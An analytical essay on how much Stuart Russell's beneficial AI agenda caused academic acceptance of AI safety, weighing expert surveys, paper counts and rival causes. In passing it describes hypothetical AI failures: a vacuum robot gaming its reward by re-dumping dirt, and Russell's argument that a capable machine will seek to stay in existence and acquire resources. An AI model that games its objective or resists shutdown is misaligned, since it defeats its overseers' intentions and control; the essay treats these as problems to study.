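# How much the beneficial AI agenda caused academic acceptance of AI safety

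## What the agenda is, what acceptance means, and what a causal claim requires

The beneficial AI agenda is a research programme and public campaign pursued since 2014 by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and his colleagues. They hold that artificial intelligence (AI) has long had the wrong goal. Researchers build machines that maximise whatever objective a designer writes down, and such a machine can do great harm if the objective leaves out something people care about. Russell wants the field to aim for machines that are provably beneficial to people. These machines would start out uncertain about what people want and have to learn it. Russell is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and wrote the standard AI textbook with Peter Norvig. The book is used by 1,500 universities, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's *Stuart Russell* (2025).

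AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm, was a marginal subject in academic computer science when Russell took it up, and it became accepted within about ten years. Much else happened in the same years, including large gifts of money and the arrival of chatbots such as ChatGPT, and some of it might have brought AI safety into universities without him. So although Russell's campaign came before the acceptance, it may not have caused it.

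### The agenda's two layers

Russell and his colleagues took the main steps within about five years:

- November 2014: Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, an essay for the online forum Edge, argues that AI should aim at intelligence provably aligned with human values.
- 2015: Thousands of people sign an open letter for "robust and beneficial" AI, and Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, give examples of the research it supports.
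- 2016: Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put the idea into mathematical form; Russell and other academics found the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, as Effective Altruism New Zealand's *Support work to reorient AI research towards provably beneficial systems* records.
- 2019: Russell publishes *Human Compatible*, a book for general readers.

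The broad layer of the agenda is the campaign to make AI "robust and beneficial". Russell and colleagues list research on unemployment, liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and privacy. They also list four problems for computer scientists: verification (proving that a system meets its specification), validity (ensuring that the specification is the right one), security against manipulation, and human control over a system once it is running. In their example of a validity failure, a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible keeps dumping the dirt it has collected so that it can clean it up again.

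The technical layer is a specific idea about how to build machines. In another short essay on Edge, Russell proposed that a machine could learn human values by watching what people do. A household robot, for example, might learn that its owner values coffee by observing their mornings. If the machine began with very broad guesses about human values and an aversion to risk, it would consult people before doing anything serious. By January 2017 he had set out three principles in slides that the Future of Life Institute (2017), the non-profit that hosted the open letter, put online. The principles were that the robot's only objective is to realise human values, that it is uncertain at first what those values are, and that human behaviour is the best evidence about them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already turned this idea into an assistance game, in which a human and a robot share the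 human's reward, but the robot does not know at the start what that reward is.

The two layers need separate answers because the evidence of their influence differs. Almost any careful piece of engineering is "robust and beneficial", so a later paper that fits the description tells us little about whether the letter influenced it. Uncertainty about the objective is a much more distinctive idea, so it is easier to tell whether a later paper uses it. It is quite possible that the letter made it respectable for professors to discuss the dangers of AI while hardly anyone took up the mathematics, and in that case a single verdict on "the agenda" would be wrong about both layers.

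### Broad and narrow AI safety

The phrase "AI safety" is similarly ambiguous. Harding and Kirk-Giannini distinguish two conceptions of the field in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025). The "Safety Conception" includes any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, while the "Catastrophic Conception" includes only or mainly research on catastrophic risks from future systems. They find researchers using both, sometimes in the same text. The Wikipedia article on AI safety, for example, begins with accidents and misuse in general and then says that the field is particularly concerned with existential risk.

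In the broad sense, AI safety covers all research on preventing unintended or harmful AI behaviour, including robustness (reliable behaviour under unfamiliar or hostile inputs), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and often fairness. In the narrow sense, it covers research on keeping very capable systems under human control. These senses only loosely match Harding and Kirk-Giannini's pair, since their Safety Conception also includes proposals for governing AI, and the catastrophes they have in mind include AI-assisted terrorism.

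*How we define AI safety* explains that the Emerging Technology Observatory, a Georgetown University data project, had to write its own definition because it found no authoritative journal, no single category in the leading repositories and no accepted standard.

Counting ethics research as safety research can more than double the size of the field whose acceptance has to be explained. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, searched them for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, and had a language model check the matches. That left 6,442 papers, or 6.3 per cent of the total. Of these, 2,874 (2.8 per cent of the total) matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords, and 609 matched both.

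Estimates of growth vary even more. According to *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, the yearly number of safety papers at three leading machine learning conferences rose more than a hundredfold from 2019 to 2026, and safety's share of accepted papers rose more than 25-fold. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety*, which covers far more articles, American output grew by 66 per cent from 2019 to 2024. The different years and venues may explain part of the gap, but much of it probably comes from how much work each source counted as safety in 2019. If the safety literature was already sizeable then, there is less growth for Russell's campaign to explain.

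The causal answer also depends on how broadly AI safety is defined. Russell hardly figures in the history of much of broad AI safety. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) traces AI ethics to older work on the social effects of algorithms and to the visible harm done by deployed systems. The more of this work the definition includes, the smaller the agenda's share of the causal credit. Russell and his students matter more in narrow AI safety, which is a smaller field, but the agenda had predecessors there. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy coined the name "AI Safety" in 2010 and presented the idea at a peer-reviewed conference the next year, according to *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016).

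Even the keywords are not neutral, because Roytburg and Miller drew their safety list from surveys organised around the five problems of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that could be credited with the acceptance instead of Russell's agenda. Their count includes a paper in Russell's tradition only if it uses vocabulary on the list. The vocabulary often overlaps; for example, the list includes "value misalignment".

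### Four measures of acceptance

Acceptance here means four measurable things: researchers call AI safety important, they publish on it, employers hire them to work on it, and conferences or journals give it a regular place.

These need not rise together. In 2016 *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* described the field as "becoming mainstream" because most top researchers had accepted its name. Five years later *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) still called AI safety a "nascent research community". It had regular workshops at large conferences and endorsements from Russell and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, but no independent conference. The two judgements are compatible because the first concerns opinion and the second concerns venues. Someone who dates acceptance by what prominent researchers said will look for causes before 2016, when Russell's campaign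 was new and language models were not yet important, while someone who dates it by a dedicated conference has to consider everything up to the 2020s.

The four measures exclude funding and the number of people in the field because a field can become large and rich outside universities while most professors ignore it. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside universities. Funding is better treated as a possible cause of academic acceptance than as a sign of it.

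### The rival drivers

Before Russell's campaign, Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a machine more intelligent than people might escape human control. Effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, built a community around that argument. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, written mostly by researchers at company laboratories, gave the field a list of technical problems. Philanthropists paid for research at CHAI and elsewhere. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy had given CHAI over $17.1 million by June 2022, according to *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*. AI companies set up safety teams. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main American society, had held a panel on long-term AI futures in 2008–09, and Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence had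 begun by the time of the open letter. Deployed systems harmed people in ways that reporters and scholars could document. From 2022, millions of people used large language models that were both capable and unreliable.

Published accounts of the field divide the credit differently. *Studying People to Study AI* names both Russell and *Concrete Problems*. Roytburg and Miller's sketch of AI safety goes from Bostrom and Yudkowsky to *Concrete Problems* without mentioning Russell. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* treats effective altruism, longtermism (the view that the far future matters greatly to what we should do now) and the study of existential risk as the field's foundation. On the 2017 slide announcing CHAI's aim, Russell himself also listed other efforts, including OpenAI, AAAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit that Yudkowsky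 co-founded.

### Channels from the sociology of science

Sociological work on how new research fields gain standing can show where to look for the effects of these drivers. Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, ask under what social conditions a movement for intellectual change emerges, gains prestige and achieves some institutional stability. They define such a movement as a collective effort to pursue a research programme "in the face of resistance from others" in the scientific or intellectual community (quoted in Understanding Society's *Mechanisms and intellectual movements*, 2014). Russell's agenda fits this definition because CHAI's stated goal is to "reorient the general thrust of AI research", and Russell's slides list reasons people gave for ignoring the problem, such as the fear that talk of risk would be bad for funding.

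*Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (Muehlhauser 2014), an interview with Frickel, sets out four propositions from Frickel and Gross. A movement is more likely to emerge when high-status people complain about the central tendencies of their field, which is why endorsement by established AI scientists matters. It is more likely to succeed when it has access to resources such as funding and employment, hence the attention to philanthropy, industry teams and academic posts. Its chances also improve with access to places where members have sustained contact with possible recruits, such as laboratories, departments and conferences. Finally, success depends on whether members can frame their ideas in terms that resonate with the concerns of people already in the field, which for computer scientists means research problems they can solve and publish. Frickel and Gross also insist that an explanation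 must specify how a field's external environment shapes a movement, which leaves room for the influence of large language models, since these came from outside the movement.

The theory can only suggest where to look. It rests on case studies, and its propositions identify conditions that make success more likely without estimating by how much. Understanding Society objects that Frickel and Gross describe favourable conditions but discuss few concrete mechanisms. Frickel told Muehlhauser that winning ideas are those whose champions organise support for them, and that the belief in science as a contest of the best ideas is largely mistaken. Weighing the evidence on that assumption would be circular, because it presupposes that campaigning like Russell's matters.

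MIRI, one of the rival organisations, published the interview in July 2014, less than four months before Russell's essay. So people there were already reading about how intellectual movements succeed.

### Counterfactuals, common causes and intermediate causes

The agenda's counterfactual contribution is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Without the agenda, acceptance might have come later, fewer people might work on AI safety, or they might work on different problems. Estimating how much the agenda caused therefore requires first describing what would have happened without it.

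An outcome is overdetermined when several causes were each enough to produce it, so that removing one changes little. Suppose that doctoral students needed a set of publishable problems before they could enter the field, and that *Concrete Problems* and the Berkeley papers could each have supplied one. Without either one, the students would still have had something to work on, so the counterfactual contribution of each on its own would be close to nothing. It would still be odd to conclude that neither had any influence.

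A common cause could have produced both the agenda and the acceptance, so that the two rose together even if the agenda had no effect. Progress in machine learning is the obvious candidate. Russell and colleagues give it as the reason research on beneficial AI had become timely, and it could have worried other computer scientists even without any letter. Bostrom's work is another candidate. In the Edge essay on learning human values, Russell credits Bostrom and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro with explaining how capable machines with the wrong values could bring disaster.

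Intermediate causes, by contrast, make the estimate too low if they are treated as independent of the agenda. An intermediate cause is a driver of acceptance that the agenda partly produced, such as a company safety team whose members trained under Russell. If we imagine that the agenda never existed but leave the team at full strength, we credit the company with part of the agenda's effect. Likewise, if Bostrom persuaded Russell, then Russell's agenda is an intermediate cause in Bostrom's effect on acceptance. Contributions estimated this way overlap, so they need not add up to 100 per cent.

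### Four tests

Because a cause has to come before its effect, timing can rule out late causes, but it is less useful for measuring how much early ones contributed. If a cause acts quickly, its effect should follow soon after. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket* finds an especially large jump in AI safety research in 2023, which fits the arrival of language models far better than a letter from 2015. But some causes take years to have an effect. A student who chose a doctoral topic because of the letter might have needed five years to publish much, and a few more to have students of their own.

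**Documented contact** is a record that connects a person or a paper to the agenda, such as a supervisor, a grant, a co-author or a citation. Citations are the weakest kind. *Studying People to Study AI* cites Russell's 2019 book for the initial focus of a field that the paper dates from the mid-2010s, so the book came too late to have caused that focus. Supervision is much stronger evidence, though not conclusive, because a student who already cared about AI safety had good reason to seek out Russell.

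One test is to compare AI safety with subfields that the agenda did not touch. If they grew just as fast, the growth had a more general cause. AI ethics is the closest comparison group. Roytburg and Miller find that 83.1 per cent of co-authorship ties join researchers of the same group, so the safety and ethics communities were fairly separate. Each produced nearly 3,000 papers, although AI ethics owed little to assistance games. The comparison is weakened by the choice of conferences, since two of the twelve have a strong ethics focus and published 1,473 papers between them, while the one specialised conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning published 130. The 2015 research priorities also covered privacy and machine ethics, so the broad layer of the agenda overlapped with AI ethics. This makes AI ethics a fairer comparison for the technical layer.

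**Removing one driver** means estimating what the remaining drivers would have done without the agenda. This method comes closest to answering the question, but it also depends most on assumptions, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose acceptance comes when the accumulated push toward it reaches 10. The agenda adds 2 a year from 2015, other drivers add 2 a year from 2016, and language models add another 6 a year from 2022.

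| Year | Total push with all drivers | Without the agenda | Without the agenda, if other drivers then add only 1 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2016 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 2017 | **10** | 4 | 2 |
| 2018 | 14 | 6 | 3 |
| 2019 | 18 | 8 | 4 |
| 2020 | 22 | **10** | 5 |
| 2021 | 26 | 12 | 6 |
| 2022 | 36 | 20 | **13** |

Acceptance comes in 2017 with all drivers at work, and in 2020 without the agenda. The agenda was therefore not necessary for acceptance, but it brought acceptance forward by three years. Someone who asked in 2026 only whether AI safety would by then be an accepted subject without Russell would answer yes and miss the three-year difference.

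The last column allows for intermediate causes. It shows the result if half of the other drivers' effect was itself due to the agenda, for example because the agenda had trained their staff or persuaded their funders. Without the agenda, the other drivers would then have added only 1 a year, acceptance would not have come until language models in 2022, and the agenda's contribution rises from three years to five. The column with all drivers, which is what people actually observed, is the same in both cases, so counting papers can't establish which estimate is right. That requires knowing who trained the staff and who persuaded the funders.

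The definition of acceptance also affects the result in the example. If the threshold is 30 instead of 10, acceptance comes in 2022 with all drivers, in 2024 without the agenda, and in 2025 if removing the agenda also weakens the other drivers. The agenda's contribution shrinks to two or three years because language models account for much of what it takes to reach the higher threshold.

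## When acceptance grew, by surveys and paper counts

AI researchers' opinion of AI safety improved markedly between 2016 and the summer of 2022, and barely changed in the year after ChatGPT came out. Papers on AI safety also multiplied, although in the largest count their number grew little faster than that of AI papers overall. Chatbots therefore came too late to cause the shift in opinion, but they could have caused some of the growth in papers, which continued after 2022.

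### Four surveys of conference authors

The best record of opinion comes from AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group that has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences four times, with mostly the same wording. Its page for the first round, *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, lists the questions, and *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* gives the sample. The second round was the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports a much larger sample for the third round.

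| Round | Dates | Researchers contacted | Replies | Want safety research prioritised more | Call Russell's problem "very important" or "among the most important" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2016 | 1,634 authors at two conferences | 352 (21%) | 49% | 34% + 5% = 39% |
| 2022 | 12 June to 3 August 2022 | about 4,271 authors at the same two conferences | 738 (17%) | 68% | 37% + 21% = 58% |
| 2023 | 5 to 24 October 2023 | 18,459 authors at six venues | 2,778 (15%) | 70% | 41% + 13% = 54% |
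| 2024 | December 2024 | 19,874 authors at six venues | 2,052 (10%) | 72% | – |

The two original conferences are NeurIPS and ICML, both on machine learning. In 2022 AI Impacts wrote to a random half of the previous year's authors, because another team was surveying the other half. In 2023 it wrote to all of them, added three conferences and a journal, and offered each respondent $50. It published the fourth round only in September 2026. The Hungarian business site Portfolio reports that this round had 1,580 replies after the researchers removed people they had invited by mistake. Portfolio's article covers the question about priority but not the one about Russell.

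Most respondents saw only a random selection of the questions, so individual questions had fewer answers than the table suggests. The question on the priority of safety research received 167 answers in 2016, 263 in 2022 and 1,329 in 2023.

### Priority for safety research

AI Impacts defined AI safety research broadly, as AI-related research that aims mainly to minimise the risks of AI systems rather than improve what they can do. It gave four examples: making machine learning algorithms easier for people to interpret, studying long-term existential risks, formal verification, and policy research on how to maximise the public benefits of AI. It then asked how much society should prioritise this research, compared with how much it does now.

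Between 2016 and 2022 the share answering "much more" rose from 14 to 33 per cent, according to AI Impacts. The share answering "more" stayed at 35 per cent, and "about the same" fell from 38 to 20. Those who wanted less went from 13 to 11 per cent. Open opposition was therefore small from the start and remained so, while the group that was content with the existing level of effort shrank by almost half. (AI Impacts originally gave the 2022 total as 69 per cent and the later journal paper gives 68, a difference that rounding or data cleaning could explain.)

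With samples of 167 and 263, sampling error alone could put the true rise anywhere from about 10 to 28 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole rise. Sampling error could easily explain the further two-point increase from 2022 to 2023.

### Russell's argument in the surveys

The surveys also come close to directly testing opinion on the agenda's founding text. In every round from 2016 to 2023, AI Impacts showed some respondents a passage from *Of myths and moonshine*, the essay with which Russell began his campaign in 2014. In it he argues that the danger of advanced AI is that a machine could make high-quality decisions in pursuit of a goal that doesn't quite match human values. He adds that any sufficiently capable machine will try to stay in existence and acquire resources, because both help it finish its task. He also argues that a machine that optimises some variables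 will often push the others, including ones people care about, to extreme values. He compares the result to the story of King Midas: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want."

Respondents then said whether the argument points at an important problem, how valuable it is to work on that problem today compared with other problems in AI, and how hard the problem is. The first question had five possible answers, from "not a real problem" to "among the most important problems in the field". The labels were the same in 2016 and 2022, and the top two were unchanged in 2023. The wording behind the table's last column is therefore comparable across the surveys, though the samples are not.

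About two thirds of respondents thought the problem was at least moderately important in 2016, rising to 82 per cent in 2022. The share choosing one of the top two answers rose from 39 to 58 per cent and then slipped to 54. The top answer alone fell from 21 to 13 per cent in the year when AI risk was in the news more than ever. The new venues don't obviously explain this fall, because Grace and colleagues found that respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML held very similar opinions to the full sample.

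Researchers were much less convinced that anyone should drop other work for this problem. In 2016 about a third rated it at least as valuable to work on as other problems in AI. By 2022 that share had risen to 60 per cent, but only 27 per cent thought it more valuable, and 40 per cent thought it less valuable. Participants in 2023 also did not generally consider it more valuable to work on at the time. In both years, 57 per cent called it harder or much harder than other problems. A professor could consistently think that Russell had found a very important problem and still not work on it, because it seemed intractable or the machines in question seemed decades away.

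### What the dates rule out

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, 119 days after AI Impacts closed its second survey. GPT-4 and two widely signed open letters on AI risk followed in 2023. None of these can therefore have contributed to the rise from 49 to 68 per cent, or to the rise in agreement with Russell.

Between 2016 and 2022, researchers came to want more safety research without expecting machines to surpass people appreciably sooner or thinking catastrophe more likely. AI Impacts asked in each survey when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance of this by 2061 in the 2016 survey and by 2060 in the 2022 survey. The median respondent's probability of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction, stayed at 5 per cent. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast moved 13 years earlier,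 to 2047, and support for safety research rose by two points.

The large change came before 2023, which suggests that alarm at rapid progress was not the main reason researchers favour safety research. The timing better fits causes that work through argument, example and respectability. Russell's campaign is one of these, but it is far from the only possible influence from those years. Others include Bostrom's book on superintelligence, the list of technical problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and the growing record of harm by deployed systems. The surveys offer some support for the influence of these harms. The median probability researchers gave to an "extremely good" outcome fell from 20 per cent in 2016 to 10 per cent in 2022, so they had become less hopeful, though not more fearful of the worst case.

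The survey dates do not rule out earlier language models as a cause of the rise in acceptance. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, and machine learning researchers knew about it long before the public had heard of chatbots, so a rise between 2016 and 2022 could have happened entirely in the last two years. An earlier survey suggests that it didn't. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 NeurIPS and ICML authors in 2019 and reported in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that a strong majority already wanted AI safety research prioritised more. AI Impacts warns that they changed the wording of many questions, so their results are not strictly comparable with those from 2016 and 2022. But if the 2019 majority was close to the 2022 one, most of the shift came before GPT-3.

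A second possibility is that support grew because new people entered the field, not because researchers changed their minds. In 2016, AI Impacts contacted every author it could, 1,634 in all. In 2022, a random half of the pool came to about 4,271, so the pool had grown at least fivefold. The median respondent in 2023 had worked in their area of AI for five years, so about half had entered it in 2018 or later. The increase in support could therefore come largely from newcomers whose views differed from those of people already in the field. The beneficial AI agenda could still have contributed, since students who first met AI through Russell's textbook or lectures would also appear as newcomers. But the data would not distinguish them from students who had read Bostrom or picked up their opinions from other students.

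Surveying the same people over time would help show whether researchers changed their minds or were replaced by others with different views. In 2022, AI Impacts wrote again to everyone who had completed the 2016 or 2019 survey to allow this comparison. But the percentages in the table come from different groups of people in each round.

The series also has no data from before the open letter for "robust and beneficial" AI. Its first round took place a year after the letter, so the 49 per cent of 2016 may already include some of the letter's effect, or it may be what researchers had thought for years. Earlier evidence, such as the AAAI panel of 2008–09, comes from small, selected groups. If the agenda influenced opinion quickly, the rise after 2016 understates its effect, because it leaves out everything the agenda had achieved by then. If opinion was already moving before 2014, the rise may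 overstate the effect, because it would partly be the continuation of an older trend.

### Why agreement with Russell does not show persuasion by Russell

Suppose 100 researchers read Russell's passage in a survey and 54 call the problem very important. Some of the 54 may have changed their minds years earlier after reading Russell. Others may have learned the argument from Bostrom or Yudkowsky. Some may have worked it out themselves after seeing a small version of the problem when they trained an agent on a badly chosen reward. Others may not have thought about the problem before the survey and found the passage plausible. Only the first group is evidence that the agenda changed opinion, and the surveys do not show how large that group is.

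Even the rise from 39 to 58 per cent doesn't show whether the beneficial AI agenda caused acceptance to grow. The same text met with more approval in 2022 than in 2016, so something about the readers had changed, but that could have happened even if nobody had read the text in between. A new argument from somebody else, or an embarrassing failure of a real system, would also have made readers more receptive to it.

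The passage is also a poor test of what is distinctive about the agenda, because it describes the problem without the solution, and Russell credits others with much of the diagnosis. A respondent could agree with every word and still think assistance games unpromising, so the answers don't support the claim that the technical layer won acceptance. The preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which reports the third round, called the passage a formulation of "the alignment problem". The journal version calls it Russell's "description of a key concern", which is the safer label, because researchers might have judged another formulation differently.

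Russell's name is another complication. The question begins with "Stuart Russell summarizes an argument", and many respondents will have learned AI from his textbook. If his name made them more inclined to agree, that would be a form of influence, and one that the theory of intellectual movements would predict. This would be easy to test by removing the name for a random half of respondents. AI Impacts did something similar with the priority question in 2023, when it gave half the sample an extra example about bias in AI systems and found no significant difference.

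### Objections to the wording

Respondents can easily agree that society should give safety research more priority, because the priority question doesn't mention what would get less. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, 68 per cent wanted more priority for safety research, but when asked to compare Russell's problem with other problems in AI, only 27 per cent thought it was more valuable to work on. The two questions also differ in subject, so the missing trade-off may not explain the whole gap. Still, the 27 per cent figure is probably a better guide to how many researchers might have considered working on narrow AI safety.

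The definition is also broad. Only one of its four examples is about existential risk, and a researcher who just wanted more interpretable models would have answered "more". The 70 per cent is therefore limited evidence that researchers accepted AI safety in the narrow sense.

The question about priority also has a baseline that changes over time, because respondents compare the priority they want safety to have with the priority they think it has at the time. If society devoted more effort to safety in 2023 than in 2022, a researcher whose ideal level stayed the same should have been less likely to ask for more. The flat result in 2023 could therefore hide a real increase in how much safety research people wanted. But the question about whether Russell's problem is important has no such baseline, and agreement there did not rise either, which makes it less likely that ChatGPT caused a large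 hidden change in opinion.

Grace and colleagues concede that small changes in wording can greatly change respondents' answers. When they asked about the automation of all occupations instead of all tasks, the forecast date moved from 2047 to 2116, although the two events sound nearly identical. This is a good reason to distrust any single percentage in the series, but less reason to distrust the trend, because AI Impacts kept the wording of the safety questions almost unchanged between rounds.

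### Objections about who replied

Between 79 and 90 per cent of the researchers contacted did not reply. If people who care about AI risk were more willing to answer a survey about it, every figure would be too high. Funding for the 2023 round came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and from Open Philanthropy, which also funded CHAI. Sceptical researchers might have been less inclined to help a group associated with concern about AI risk.

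Grace and colleagues reply that they took care to prevent this. Their invitations described the topic vaguely, as the future of AI progress, and the $50 was meant to attract people with no particular interest in the subject. Only 10.3 per cent of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of machines smarter than people. The survey team also used public information about people's careers to compare 369 respondents with 589 non-respondents. People in industry were 61 per cent as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69 per cent as likely to respond as the average person invited.

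The survey's shortage of people from industry does little harm here, because the question is about academic acceptance. The shortage of senior people could matter more, because they control appointments and doctoral places, but their views in the survey were not very different. Of all participants, 58 per cent gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance, compared with 56 per cent of those with over 10,000 citations and 48 per cent of those with 20 years or more in their field.

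These checks compare people's careers, but their opinions are what matter. The paper also acknowledges that the survey emails linked to earlier surveys and named some of the researchers and their institutions, so curious recipients could work out what the survey was about. The earlier results had received much publicity by 2022.

Falling response rates alone could have produced the trend. If the people who received the priority question were typical of all who replied, then in 2016, out of every 100 researchers contacted, about 10 replied and wanted more priority for safety, and about 11 replied and did not. In 2022 those numbers were 12 and 5. Almost all of the change is in the second group. These numbers are consistent with nobody changing their mind and half of the unconvinced no longer answering surveys.

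The other answers count against this explanation. If worried researchers had made up a growing part of the sample, the median probability of an extremely bad outcome should have risen along with support for safety research, but it was 5 per cent in 2016, 2022 and 2023. People who had thought more about the subject gave higher probabilities, so an influx of them should have raised the median. This argument is weaker for the 2024 round. The response rate fell to 10 per cent, and Portfolio reports that the median answer to a question about human extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 5 to 10 per cent. That might reflect a real change of opinion during 2024 or a change in who replied.

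### What researchers say when asked differently

Portfolio cites a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 per cent of respondents to an open question named existential risk as their primary concern. As Portfolio notes, this doesn't contradict the AI Impacts results, because someone can take an extreme risk seriously while worrying more about other things. But it does show that answers depend heavily on how the question is asked. Most researchers will agree that a problem is important when a survey states it clearly, but that doesn't mean they were already thinking about it.

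The AI Impacts respondents ranked their worries similarly when given a list. In 2023, 86 per cent thought that AI making it easy to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, the highest figure among eleven scenarios. In 2024, according to Portfolio, it was 83 per cent, against 46 and 43 per cent for two scenarios about powerful AI systems with the wrong goals, the two closest to Russell's argument. Although a majority in 2023 called Russell's problem very important, 55 per cent of those asked said that people's concerns about future risks from AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. The question didn't separate types of concern, so it isn't clear whether they meant concerns like Russell's or fears drawn from films.

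Grace and colleagues list several other surveys, with mixed results. In 2022, 36 per cent of 327 computational linguists agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war, and 64 per cent disagreed. In 2023, 72 per cent of 216 computer science professors were somewhat or extremely optimistic about where AI would end up. Neither survey measured whether respondents thought safety research was worthwhile, but both make it hard to argue that academics accepted AI safety because they had come to expect disaster.

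Prominent researchers sounded more worried in interviews. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, although the academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. The sample was small and chosen for standing, so it doesn't show what proportion of the field agrees, but it does suggest that by 2025 such fears were common among people whom younger researchers look up to.

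### Counting papers

Publications are another of the four measures of acceptance. *AI safety: state of the field through quantitative lens* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) found a significant increase in research activity since 2015. The open letter and the research priorities that accompanied it appeared in January of that year, but papers take time to write, and many of those published in 2015 must already have been under way. The letter may have contributed to the growth that followed, but deep learning could equally have contributed, since it was expanding the whole of AI research and giving people more systems to worry about.

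The Emerging Technology Observatory's count is much larger, at about 45,000 articles on AI safety from 2018 to 2023. Annual output grew by 312 per cent over that period, but safety's share of all AI research stayed near 2 per cent.

These articles belong to broad AI safety, which can include a paper on stopping an image classifier from misreading a road sign with stickers on it, or one on working out which parts of an X-ray led a model to its diagnosis. Both kinds of work have obvious commercial and medical uses, so engineers would have had reasons to do them even if Russell had never written about AI risk. We therefore cannot credit his campaign with growth in the total without knowing what sort of papers produced it. Citation patterns can help us find out.

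The steady share matters more than the fourfold growth. The number of safety papers can rise because AI research is expanding, because safety makes up a larger share of it, or both. If the share was exactly the same in 2023 as in 2018, safety research grew only as fast as AI research as a whole, and almost any subfield of average popularity would also have grown by 312 per cent. The agenda was meant to change the direction of AI research, and we would expect a constant share if the direction had stayed the same.

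The share of safety papers could still have grown, since 1.5 per cent and just under 2.5 per cent both round to 2. Even with a rise that large, AI research as a whole would have had to grow about two and a half times to produce the fourfold increase in safety papers, so general expansion would still account for more of the increase than the gain in share.

The starting year also matters. In the Observatory's newer figures, which run from 2019 to 2024, American output grew by only 66 per cent. Either output grew much faster in other countries, or much of the earlier increase came between 2018 and 2019, or the Observatory revised its counts between editions. None of these would make the 312 per cent figure wrong, but they make it an unreliable basis for dating the growth.

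*How much of ML research is about AI safety* reports that safety's share at the most prestigious conferences has risen more than 25-fold since 2019, so safety does seem to have gained ground there. The Observatory counts AI articles from everywhere, including many that apply existing methods to farming, medicine or finance, so a new concern among leading machine learning researchers could take years to show up in its count. The two results are compatible if safety became fashionable at the top of the field while the rest carried on as before. The top of the field matters more for academic acceptance because prestige and good jobs are decided there. But the rise at these conferences runs to 2026, well after language models became famous, whereas the documented change in opinion was over by August 2022.

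Many researchers who thought safety deserved more work were also evidently not doing that work themselves. In 2022, 27 per cent of survey respondents thought Russell's problem more valuable to work on than others, but safety made up only about 3 per cent of the conference papers in Roytburg and Miller's count. Convincing more researchers that safety was important would have done little to change this if they lacked a problem they could solve, a grant to pay for the work or a job in which to do it.

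## Endorsement by established AI scientists, 2008 to 2021

AI researchers' opinion of AI safety improved before ChatGPT, so something earlier must have changed minds or made people more willing to speak. Endorsement by senior scientists is a good candidate. In 2010 the people best known for worrying that machines might escape human control were philosophers, futurists and science-fiction writers, and a doctoral student who raised the subject risked looking unserious. Half of a university department could have privately thought the worry reasonable and still kept quiet, each expecting the others to laugh. When the president of the field's main society signs a statement on the subject, people in the department learn that it is safe to raise and that their colleagues know this too. Endorsement can therefore change what people say and work on even if nobody changes their mind about the risk.

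Two groups of senior scientists lent AI safety credibility. One formed around the leaders of AAAI from 2008, and the other around Russell from 2014. If the AAAI group would have made the subject respectable without Russell's group, the beneficial AI agenda deserves little credit for the effect of senior scientists' endorsements.

### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

In 2008, Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who was then president of AAAI, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. He chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI asked the panel to respond to concerns about people losing control of intelligent machines, and mentioned the statistician I. J. Good's idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever more intelligent machines. The 25 members included Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun and Tom Dietterich, but not Russell.

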